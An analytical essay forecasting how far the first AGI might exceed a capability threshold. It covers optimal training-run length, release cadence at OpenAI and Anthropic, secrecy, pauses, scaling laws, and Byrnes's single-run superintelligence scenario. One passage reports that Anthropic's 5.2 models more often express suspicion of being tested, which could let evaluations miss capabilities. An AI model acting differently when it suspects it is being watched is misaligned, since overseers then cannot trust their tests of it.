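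Suppose a developer wants to maximize the effective compute in a training run that ends by a deadline, and must use the technology available when the run starts. The effective compute it can apply per month grows at a continuous rate *r* while it delays the start. A run of length *L* that ends at the deadline therefore collects a total proportional to *L* × e^(−*rL*). The first factor is the time spent training, and the second is the reduction from starting earlier with worse technology. Making the run slightly longer raises the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/*L* and lowers the second at a proportional rate of *r*, so the total is largest when *L* = 1/*r*.

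During a run of that length, the frontier grows by a factor of e^(*r* × 1/*r*) = e, or about 2.7, whatever the value of *r*. A developer that completed such runs back to back would use about 2.7 times as much effective compute in each run as in the one before. If progress became twice as fast, the developer's best run would be half as long and this factor would stay the same. If scores also rise by a fixed amount each time effective compute doubles, then *g* doubles while *T* halves, so the largest possible margin doesn't change and faster progress alone would not give this developer a larger first step.

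The optimum is also quite flat. If *r* is 1 a year, so that effective compute grows 2.7-fold annually, the best run lasts 12 months. A six-month run uses 82 percent as much effective compute, and a two-year run uses 74 percent. Since halving the run loses less than a fifth of the effective compute, competition to release models early could easily keep runs well below the limit.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated *r* from the trends of the time. They put the continuous annual growth rate at 0.28 for hardware performance per dollar, 0.54 for algorithmic efficiency and 1.03 for spending. The table compares their published results with 1/*r*.

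| What improves while the developer waits | *r* per year | 1/*r* | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and spending | 1.31 | 9.2 months | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and spending | 1.85 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| All three, with new hardware added during the run | not a single rate | does not apply | 10.2 months |

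The fourth limit was originally about 2.5 months, which doesn't follow from the growth rates. Sevilla and colleagues corrected the table in June 2023, although parts of the article's text still give the old figure. In May 2026 they added the last case, in which a developer can add new chips during a run. Rising budgets are then no longer a reason to delay the start, but the run still uses the algorithms it began with. This case needs a longer equation, which does give 10.2 months.

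These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the estimate of algorithmic progress came from image recognition and predates most work on large language models. Epoch AI more recently calculated that the longest sensible run is 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, assuming that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and hardware improves 1.35-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates of algorithmic progress that range from a halving of the required compute every eight months to a fourfold efficiency gain each year. With the same hardware trend, these imply limits of about nine and seven months, respectively.

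The newer calculation leaves out spending because developers can probably add chips during a run. But those chips must still use the algorithms the run started with. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Putting those rates into the May 2026 equation, along with the newer figures for hardware and algorithms, gives a best run length of between six and seven months. This rough calculation is not a published estimate, but it suggests that 8.6 months is more likely to be too long than too short.

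The factor of 2.7 covers only the trends included in *r*, and a bigger budget makes the step larger still. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as in the estimate Shah and colleagues cite, and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and nearly sixfold in 8.6 months. At 15 index points a year, a developer that trained one model at a time, each for 8.6 months, would overshoot the threshold by at most about 11 points.

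### Whether developers follow the calculation

A student who worked with Epoch AI researchers in 2023 tested the theory on records of 95 training runs and published the results as *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*. The longest run, from 2019, lasted six months. That exceeded the shortest theoretical limit, which was 5.4 months using an updated estimate for algorithms, but was within the others.

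The reasoning behind the limits held up less well. Developers who carefully weighed an early start against better hardware would tend to train on new chips, but the average run used a type of chip that had been on sale for two and a half years and got roughly half as much computing per dollar as the best available hardware offered. Longer runs also got much more computing per dollar, even among the larger ones, so most developers could have got more computing for their money by training for longer. People associated with EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, said that hardware and algorithms improve too unpredictably to plan around.

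Two of the theory's assumptions are also doubtful. New chips appear every year or two, not continuously, so delaying a run by a month usually brings no better hardware. And a developer can use its chips for something else when a run ends, so training for a short time on many chips is cheaper than the theory assumes.

Sevilla and colleagues anticipated the objection that developers don't optimise the length of their runs. They argued that developers start runs at many different times, and that the developer whose run is closest to the best length will have the most compute-intensive model in any given quarter. Frontier runs could therefore stay within the limit even if nobody calculates it. But this selection depends on compute being the main difference between competing models, and a flat optimum makes it weak. The theory is therefore more useful as an upper limit on run length than as a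 prediction of it.

Frontier runs are getting closer to that ceiling. Epoch AI examined 38 language models that were among the five largest when published, and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The same trend implies runs of roughly seven months in late 2026, though developers rarely publish the real figures.

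### How often OpenAI and Anthropic release models

Leading developers now release models much more often than once every seven months. The table counts each release in 2025 and 2026 that was its company's most capable so far, leaving out "Pro" versions and models available only to selected organisations. Most dates and scores come from Epoch AI, but the date for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the date for Fable 5.2 from Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

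| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First model counted | o3, April 16, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 24, 2025 |
| Last model counted | GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 9, 2026 |
| Number of models | 8 | 11 |
| Median interval | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Shortest interval | 4 weeks (GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4) | 12 days (Opus 4.8 to Fable 5) |
| Longest interval | 18 weeks (GPT-5 to GPT-5.2) | 12 weeks (3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4) |
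| Largest known gain in one step | 5 to 6 points (GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra) | 5 points (Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6) |

If runs take about seven months, these companies must either overlap their training or make several releases from one pretrained model. The interval between models can therefore be shorter than a run, and a developer that staggers its projects can take small steps even if each project is long.

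The irregular steps matter because the threshold is more likely to fall inside a large step than a small one. Suppose AGI had been defined as a score picked at random from the range OpenAI's models crossed, from 147 for o3 to 166 for Astra (the score in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*). The first model above that score would have exceeded it by 1.5 to 2 points on average. The result for Anthropic's models up to Fable 5 is similar. Part of this margin comes from errors in the scores, which make some steps look larger than they were. Recent public releases are therefore a reason to expect a small margin on the broad index, if the developer's first AGI comes from the same kind of sequence.

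The gap is often smaller still across the whole industry, since several companies work in parallel. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead on the index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that a model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. A long wait for a better model doesn't guarantee a large step, however. GPT-4 had led for roughly a year before that period, but Claude 3 Opus overtook it by only 0.3 points, because rivals had spent the year catching up.

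### Secrecy and missed detections

These intervals are all between public releases, and developers see their own systems earlier. If a company delays releasing a model, the first AGI the public sees can exceed the threshold by up to *g* times the sum of the interval and the delay.

Fable 5, for example, came out 12 days after Opus 4.8. The simple model predicts a gain of half a point over that interval, but the actual gain was 4.8 points. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use, and its staff had by then been using an early version of Mythos Preview for 15 weeks. At the usual rate, 15 weeks of progress adds 4.3 points. Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are different models, so the close match may be partly luck, but much of what looked like a sudden step to customers was probably earlier progress released late.

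Earlier versions can also stay private. Mathematicians use the programming language Lean to write proofs that a computer can check. Mediasat reported that about 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 30 hours, while an earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. Anthropic offered its customers only the faster version. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* reported that selected partners also had Fable 5.2 for some time before its release.

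Each time a developer's test misses an AGI, the next system adds another *gT* to the margin. With eight weeks between models, one miss raises the largest possible margin from 2.3 to 4.6 points. Misses may become more likely as models get better at recognising tests. Denar quoted Anthropic as warning that the 5.2 models express suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

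### Pauses

The effect of a pause depends on what stops. If all research and training stop for three months, *T* grows by three months but capability doesn't rise, so the next step is no larger. If only testing or new training runs stop while research continues, the next system includes three extra months of progress, or nearly four points. A pause in sales doesn't change what the developer has already observed. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later restored it, which disrupted customers' use of the models, but the company had already observed their capabilities.

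Even if one developer halted completely, chipmakers and builders would keep working. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site would be about 1.8 times as powerful after a six-month pause. A developer with access to such a site could then make its first new training run unusually large. A pause meant to give people more time to prepare could therefore be followed by a bigger step than usual, unless the developer first trained and tested intermediate systems.

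### Skipped generations and sudden increases in compute

The simple model also fails if a developer deliberately skips sizes. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each main GPT release used to be about 100 times larger than the one before. On the index, GPT-4 scores 126, about 13 points more than a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. Epoch AI puts progress before April 2024 at about eight points a year, so the gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at that rate. The scores are less certain for such early models, and OpenAI had surely tested intermediate versions. But a member of the public who moved from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 would have noticed a much larger step than any in the table of recent releases.

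GPT-5 broke with this pattern. Continuing it would have taken about 10^27 operations of pretraining, according to Transformer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 6.6 × 10^25, or one-fifteenth as much, but marks the figure as speculative. Smaller increases in size and more frequent releases make a large first step less likely, though OpenAI could return to the earlier pattern.

A developer might also have enough compute for a much larger run at short notice. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that most of AI companies' research and development compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that they never release. If a developer normally gives a fifth of its development compute to the final run and suddenly gives it all, the run becomes five times larger without any new chips. If effective compute ordinarily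 grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation, a fivefold increase is worth about eight months of progress, or ten points, which is several times the usual step.

The conversion is crude because it treats extra hardware as equal to better algorithms, and GPT-4.5 is a reason to doubt that. OpenAI released this large pretrained model in February 2025. It scored 138 on the index, five points less than o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI also found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. But GPT-4.5 scored eight points more than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model either. A much larger training run can therefore bring a big gain over models of the same kind without producing a new leader.

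A developer can also make this kind of jump only once, because when the final run already uses all the company's computing power, the next fivefold increase requires new hardware. At the current rate of growth, the largest data centre would take about 16 months to become five times as powerful.

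## Whether one training run could pass from unimpressive to superhuman

A system might improve enormously within a single training run, as a baby does as it grows up, as well as between one finished model and the next. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that engineers could write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educate it, instead of trying to program an adult mind. He expected this to take several attempts, in which an experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another.

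The length of a training run would set the time between iterations. If a machine took 20 years to mature, its developer would see very few finished systems, and each could differ greatly from the last. But the developer could notice the machine's ability before training ended, just as people can tell that a child is clever before the child grows up.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes predicts an AI that learns from scratch, somewhat as a child does, but matures in weeks. He thinks this kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing humans within two years, and possibly within one training run. If he is right, the first AGI could easily be mature when it arrives.

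### The steps of Byrnes's argument

The argument depends on an algorithm that nobody has discovered. Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean a system that could, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. This is a stricter test than doing most of the intellectual work of a capable person. He believes language models will never pass it, though he doesn't defend this in the essay. Groups of people do pass it, which he attributes mostly to a learning algorithm in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He expects this algorithm to be fairly simple because the instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome.

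He guesses that it could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one consumer graphics card. That would take about a thousandth of the computing used to train language models in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, which took 2 × 10^25 operations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10^22.

Byrnes thinks that once this kind of AI does something impressive that language models can't, 0 to 30 person-years of research would take it to superintelligence, meaning a system that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years. By contrast, he says, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

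His reason for such a low number is that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text. Imitation quickly makes them useful, but it is unclear how they can go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would probably also stop it from doing useful intellectual work. By the time it was useful, its developers would have solved the hard problems. They could then make it larger and faster, or run many copies that share what they learn.

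Byrnes puts the gap between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence at zero to two years. He says only that he wouldn't rule out the low end, where a single training run crosses both thresholds, perhaps within the same week. He does expect superintelligence to arrive before anyone has deployed the new kind of AI widely, and perhaps before its developers have finished testing it. The system wouldn't know everything, but it could study an unfamiliar subject for a day and surpass the world's experts. It would therefore have high readiness as well as a large margin.

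### How much computing a childhood takes

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a draft report that used biological comparisons to forecast when AI would transform the world. One comparison treats a human upbringing as a training run. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in 30 years (roughly 10^9 seconds). That much computing cost about $10 million in 2019, according to Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021).

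Cotra gave this estimate only 5 percent of the weight in her forecast. She also assumed that a computer would need around 1,000 times as many operations as a brain, partly because existing models needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She pointed out that even with that factor, many companies could probably have afforded to train such a system already, but none had done so. She counted this as major evidence against the estimate. Byrnes replied that no company could have trained such a system without the right algorithm, which nobody had found.

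Byrnes also thought that a computer should need fewer operations than a brain. For example, some circuits of neurons do nothing but send a wave of activity around a loop. Simulating 30 such neurons and all their connections takes a lot of computing, but a programmer could replace the simulation with one line of code that calculates a sine wave. He was exploring what would follow if a brain-like algorithm existed, and he called his conclusions "plausible", by which he meant a probability above about 25 percent.

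Language models have since gone well past the lifetime estimate, Cotra's figure for a human upbringing. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), and GPT-4 took 20 times the lifetime estimate. Neither was an AGI by any demanding definition. This result is consistent with Byrnes's view that language models use the wrong algorithm, but it also fits Cotra's assumption that computers need much more computation than a brain does. It doesn't support Byrnes's 2025 figure of 2 × 10^22 operations, which is a fiftieth of the lifetime estimate and comes from his own views about what the brain computes.

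Byrnes estimated the training time from AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar's training took 14 days and about 10^23 operations. At the same speed, 10^24 operations would take 140 days, so the machine would go through 30 years of experience at about 80 times human speed. The comparison works only if developers can divide a brain-like algorithm among many chips as easily as they divided AlphaStar.

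### Speeding up the training first

By 2025 Byrnes expected a system to go from a blank start to adult human level in only a couple of weeks. He asks why anyone would start a year-long training run when they could spend a few months speeding up the algorithm first. If three months of work made training four times faster, the run would take three months and finish in month 6 instead of month 12, and every later run would also take only three months. Even if the work made training only one-third faster, the first run would still finish in month 12.

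If this is right, slow training can't hold up the final approach to superintelligence, because researchers would make the algorithm fast while it was still obscure. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, gives this some support. He guesses that engineers can make a careless first version of a training program perhaps 20 times faster on the same hardware, which would cut a year of training to 18 days. But he also says that such improvements are specific to a model's size and hardware. Work on toy models would therefore only partly carry over to a full-length run.

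Developers may also use a faster algorithm to train a larger model instead of finishing sooner. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicted that language-model runs would stop getting longer and perhaps become shorter, because algorithms were improving faster. But Epoch AI measured a trend towards longer runs from 2020 onwards, even though algorithms improved throughout. Byrnes lists more neurons as one way to improve on a human brain, so developers of brain-like systems would also be tempted to build larger models.

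The number of chips is not the main obstacle to a two-week run. Byrnes imagines researchers using about ten H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. Each can perform up to about 10^15 operations a second, so ten would take 23 days to perform 2 × 10^22 operations at full speed, or about two months at a more realistic 40 percent. Forty chips would cut that to two weeks, and many university departments could afford to rent them.

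The need to learn things in the right order is a harder limit. Fitting 20 years of growing up into two weeks would require training to run about 520 times as fast as human development. Byrnes assumes a speed-up of at least a hundredfold, but at 100 times human speed, training would take over ten weeks. The rest of the speed-up would have to come from more powerful hardware, using time better than a human child does, or having experiences in parallel.

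In the discussion of the 2021 essay, Byrnes illustrated parallel experience with ten copies of a system that resembles an eight-year-old's brain. One reads about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, and a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality. The question is whether, an hour later, the developer can combine all ten lessons in one system. Today's neural networks learn in roughly this way. A commenter noted that DeepMind trained its game-playing systems quickly by running hundreds or thousands of games at once, each at an ordinary speed. The commenter also thought that harder and more varied tasks would allow even more parallel training.

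Byrnes agreed in part, but said that some lessons depend on earlier ones, as when a student has to learn multiplication before advanced algebra. He didn't know whether parallel experience could cut 30 years of learning to 15, five or two. If only three years' worth had to happen in order, it would take 14 days at the 80-fold speed of the AlphaStar comparison. That would require copies to do about nine-tenths of the learning in parallel, which nobody has been able to test because nobody has a brain-like algorithm.

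Fast training also makes the single-run scenario less likely in one respect, because a team that can train a complete system every two weeks could do 52 runs in two years, and will probably train some bad systems first. Byrnes estimated in 2021 that developers might need only one or two full-length runs, plus many smaller studies. He cited GPT-3, which he believed OpenAI had trained at full size only once, after using smaller experiments to choose the settings. But if small experiments are informative enough for the first full run to succeed, the developer can probably also use them to get some idea of how capable the result will be.

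### AlphaZero and the human range

Byrnes compares his hypothetical system to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. He says it took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to make it far better than any human.

DeepMind published training curves for AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program that played only Go. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, read the curves as showing a rating of about 2,400 after 15 hours, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player. After 40 hours the rating was about 4,000, somewhat better than the best human, so one training run went from very good to superhuman in 25 hours.

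Progress in computer chess and Go was much slower overall. As Greenblatt pointed out, programs took many years to get from amateur to champion level in either game, and Go programs that drew on human games and rules of thumb were already fairly strong before AlphaGo Zero. Someone who followed the field would have seen many weaker programs first.

Board games are also unusually well suited to this kind of training. Their rules are fixed, and a computer can simulate them exactly. Every game ends with a clear result that can be used to train the program. A program that plays itself always has a well-matched opponent, and losing a million games uses only electricity. By contrast, a company founder may need five years to learn whether a decision was good, and even then luck may explain the outcome. A system that learned to run companies by trial and error would need a very realistic simulation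 to practise millions of times.

Byrnes can answer that people learn to run companies without millions of attempts, so a good enough algorithm wouldn't need them either. But that answer relies on the brain's algorithm, which no one has discovered yet. AlphaZero's speed isn't evidence that such an algorithm would pass through the human range as quickly, because much of what made that speed possible came from the game itself.

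### When a run crosses the threshold

Suppose a training run lasts two weeks and its chips work at a constant speed throughout. If the run uses ten times the computing needed for AGI, the system crosses the threshold a tenth of the way through, after about 34 hours. If it uses only 1.2 times what is needed, the system crosses five-sixths of the way through, with 56 hours left.

David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2018 that after 30 hours of a 13-day training run in Go, AlphaZero overtook the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading program, after four hours of a nine-hour run.

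A developer with an unfamiliar algorithm could easily give it ten times too much computing, because nobody would know how much it needed. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) points out that today's leading companies could quickly supply enough computing to train brain-sized models of a new kind. A single run could then reach AGI early in training and keep improving for a long time.

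How far the system improved would depend on how much ability each increase in computing added. Greenblatt measures ability in standard deviations of human performance. He places a skilled Go player at two above the human median, the best human at about 4.5, and a strongly superhuman system at 7.5. He estimates that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computing, but he expects AI in general to gain about 1.2 when it is matching top human experts, though he can imagine a gain of four to six at the point of AGI. The table applies these rates to a two-week run that ends exactly at the strongly superhuman level.

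| Gain for each tenfold increase in computing | Extra computing from skilled to strongly superhuman | When the run reaches the skilled level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 standard deviations | 8 times | after 41 hours |
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times | after 14 hours |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times | after 36 minutes |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times | after 32 seconds |

The last row is hardly a realistic training run. At that rate, a developer would need many increases in computing to get from skilled to strongly superhuman, and would see many systems in between. For one run to cover the whole range, each increase in computing has to improve performance at least about as much as it did for AlphaZero.

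Even then, the first AGI that the developer observes doesn't have to be superhuman, because the developer can test checkpoints during the run. At four standard deviations for each tenfold increase, a developer that tests every 24 hours would see a system at 2.9 standard deviations on the first day and 4.1 on the second. The system would overtake the best human during the third day, and the developer could still stop the run with 11 days left. If the developer tests nothing until the run ends, the first system it examines will be at 7.5.

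Byrnes worries that nobody will look in time because the algorithm may still seem like a minor research project. Tests may also miss what the system can do. He expects it to keep learning after training, so it might fail a test one day and work out the answer later.

Unfinished checkpoints can mislead in other ways too. In many training runs, the developer adjusts the parameters by large amounts at first and smaller amounts towards the end, and the model often improves noticeably as the adjustments shrink. A checkpoint from the middle of the run can therefore look worse than a finished model trained with the same amount of computing. A very large model early in its training is also usually worse than a smaller one that has used the same computing to train for longer.

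For both reasons, Greenblatt thinks comparisons within one run can make progress look faster than it is. The final version of AlphaGo Zero was larger and trained for much longer, and it seems to have needed more computing to reach Elo ratings of both 2,400 and 4,000. A developer can measure progress more fairly by copying a checkpoint and finishing the copy's training with smaller adjustments. This takes extra computing, but much less than starting again.

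### Replies from people who expect more gradual progress

Greenblatt thinks there is about a 65 percent chance that AGI will come mainly from language models if it arrives before 2035, but his objections to Byrnes don't depend on this. He expects any new kind of AI to appear first in an inefficient version that needs a large cluster of computers. He thinks somebody will train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using such a cluster, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

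Suppose Byrnes is right that ten H100s would eventually be enough, but the first workable version is 1,000 times less efficient, a factor that Greenblatt suggests. It would then need 10,000 H100s for the same length of time. Large AI companies have that many, so the first AGI of this kind would probably come from a well-funded developer rather than a small group in a basement. It could be expensive to train and still have plenty of room for improvement.

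Byrnes answers that researchers will have found most of the efficiency gains before the algorithm does anything impressive. Greenblatt offers language models as a counterexample. He says their core ideas would fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting from those ideas to current systems took many years of research.

That disagreement led Byrnes to examine how language models had improved. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* referring readers to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He says the usual story, in which thousands of small improvements add up to an enormous gain, is somewhat misleading. To the extent it is true, he attributes it to language models' heavy use of data and computing, which a brain-like system wouldn't share.

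Byrnes's main source is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure what each contributed. Together, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. According to Byrnes, much of the rest comes from two changes that matter more as models grow. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. He estimates that other improvements to the core learning algorithm have added only about a factor of ten since 2018.

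Byrnes sees this as modest support for his view that researchers quickly get close to the limit of what an algorithm can do. He calls his reading of the evidence "a big 'if'" and says he has no experience training language models. But the finding also creates a problem for him, because if the benefits of a new design grow with scale, small experiments won't reveal all of them, and developers with the most computing will have an advantage. A new algorithm might then look unremarkable in a small project but perform surprisingly well when a large company trains it. That would still be a sudden gain, but it would need far more computing than Byrnes expects.

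Even the smaller efficiency gains that Byrnes accepts could shorten training considerably. Researchers recently trained a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for $73 instead of about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. If a brain-like system benefited only from the algorithmic and engineering gains, the combined factor would be 12.5. A first version without those gains would need nearly six months for a run that later took two weeks, unless its developers used more chips.

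Greenblatt also expects developers to combine a new algorithm with imitation of human text, which would give the system useful abilities earlier and make progress smoother. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because a system trained to imitate would learn to repeat a puzzling statement, while a person would ask what it means. Greenblatt responds that developers only need to find some way to benefit from human data, and that they will have a strong incentive to find one.

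Another commenter argued that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. A system with only some of them might be a very expensive AGI or one about as capable as an unskilled worker. But engineers don't have to follow evolution's order. As a further comment pointed out, a modern steam engine copied piece by piece may not work at all until the last piece is in place.

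Byrnes accepts that brain-like systems will work badly before they work well, but he claims that few people will notice the bad versions because language models will already outperform them at everything they do. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years therefore depends on how good language models are. As language models improve, a new system has to do more to count as impressive, which leaves less distance between that point and superintelligence. When Byrnes published the essay in June 2025, language models were much weaker than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so his estimate is easier to believe now, but it also describes a smaller gap.

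Alexander doubts that a new kind of AI would start far behind and then leap ahead. He argues that as long as language models keep improving with scale, leading companies have little reason to take a risk on anything else. If progress stops, they will try alternatives researchers have already proposed, and he expects improvement to continue from about the same level at about the same rate. His argument assumes that the successful alternative will benefit from large amounts of computing much as language models do, which Byrnes denies.

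In one version of Byrnes's scenario, a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group has built powerful AI. Greenblatt gives this about a 3 percent chance, though he might go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree with him. He gives about a 10 percent chance to a less extreme surprise, in which a new approach or a large algorithmic advance brings a sudden gain worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research. At the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, that would be about 30 points, several times the largest step between recent releases from OpenAI or Anthropic.

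## Why a developer would put its compute into a few large runs

A developer that put nearly all its compute into one large training run every year or two would have few chances to see a weak AGI before a strong one. People often picture the industry this way, but this combines two separate claims, that developers do only a few large runs and that these runs take most of their development compute. The first can be true without the second. A company that does only two large runs a year, each using 5 percent of its compute, has 90 percent left for other work.

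One could infer opposite trends from the number of large runs and from their share of a developer's compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will give about 20 percent of its compute to training runs and 35 percent to research experiments, while the training runs still use more than 20 times as much compute as in 2024. The number of large runs limits how many new systems there are to test, and their share of the compute affects how well the developer can prepare for each run and how much larger it could suddenly make the next one.

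### Ten small models and one large one

The main technical reason to concentrate compute is that ten small models don't add up to one large one. Scaling laws, equations that predict a model's performance from the size of its training run, show by how much. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one to more than 400 models:

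L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because the next word is not always predictable. The other two terms make up the *reducible loss*, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

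Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. If a developer always chooses the best balance between model size and data, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is the compute and α and β are the scaling exponents for size and data. The 2022 estimates were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the power is about −0.154, and ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent.

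That fit contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and found that the published equation did not match them. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the results too much. The new fit has exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658, which raise the cut from 30 to 34 percent. It also agrees with the two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used, which had led them to recommend about 20 tokens per parameter.

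They had tested that advice by training a model called Chinchilla with about 5.8 × 10^23 operations. Under the corrected law, a well-balanced run of that size ends with a reducible loss of 0.157. If the developer splits the same compute among ten runs, each ends at 0.237, about 50 percent higher. The total losses differ by only 4 percent (1.97 and 2.05), because no model can remove most of the loss. The developer could average the ten models' predictions, which usually helps a little, but would then have to run all ten for every answer.

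Under the same law, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute. A developer might therefore prefer to use its compute for something else, and should first look hard for improvements that need less of it.

Better data is one of them. The law only compares runs on the same kind of data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by someone who trains models, explains that a model trained on ordinary web pages learns forum slang and celebrity gossip long before it learns much advanced mathematics. A much smaller model can learn that mathematics if the developer selects or creates data that is rich in it. The essay attributes much recent progress to such data, including small models that outperform huge ones from a few years earlier.

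### One model for every user

A company pays for a training run once, however many people use the result. A company with hundreds of millions of customers can therefore justify spending far more on a run than one selling a specialised product, and a single general model can serve all those customers.

A large run can also produce a fairly small model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. Developers often train a smaller model on far more data because it will be cheaper to run. On the corrected law, a model half the size of Chinchilla could match its loss with about 2.5 times as much data and 26 percent more training compute, and each answer would cost roughly half as much. But a model less than about one-seventh of Chinchilla's size could not match its loss with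 any amount of data. Developers who want models that are cheap to run therefore do larger training runs, and the resulting models are readier for use.

A single run can also combine many improvements. Suppose researchers find ten changes that each make training 20 percent more efficient. If the gains multiply, a run with all ten is 6.2 times as efficient as before. A developer that instead split its compute evenly among ten models, with one improvement in each, would give each model about a fiftieth as much effective compute as the combined run. In practice some improvements overlap or interfere, so the developer has to test the combination, which also uses compute.

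### Predicting a large run from small ones

Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a developer can usually train a very large model only once, so it needs to choose good *hyperparameters* before it starts. These are settings such as how much each training step changes the model's parameters.

A developer can use small runs, which take little compute, to choose its large ones. If it increases model size and data in proportion, the compute for a run rises with the square of the model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

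However, small runs are informative only if researchers tune them thoroughly. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they could not get a usable scaling law. They got a rough one with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256. Small models need this effort because they are more sensitive to their hyperparameters. At 4 million parameters, 8 percent of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. Even so, trying 256 combinations at both 4 million and 34 million parameters would use only about a quarter as much compute as a single billion-parameter run.

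Forecasts based on small runs can be very accurate. The Marin Community, which trains open models, registered in advance a forecast for a run of 10^23 operations. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2 percent of the final loss, according to the group's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. Outside language modeling, *Predict before you train* (2026) predicted the losses of five particle-physics models to within 1 percent, although their runs used up to 113 times as much compute as any run used to fit the forecast.

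These percentages make the errors look smaller than they are, because the total loss includes a part that never changes. At Chinchilla's size on the corrected law, a 1 percent error in the total loss is equivalent to a factor of about two in compute. A 0.2 percent error is equivalent to only about 15 percent more or less compute. At the 12-fold annual growth in effective compute used earlier, that is about three weeks of progress, or less than one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

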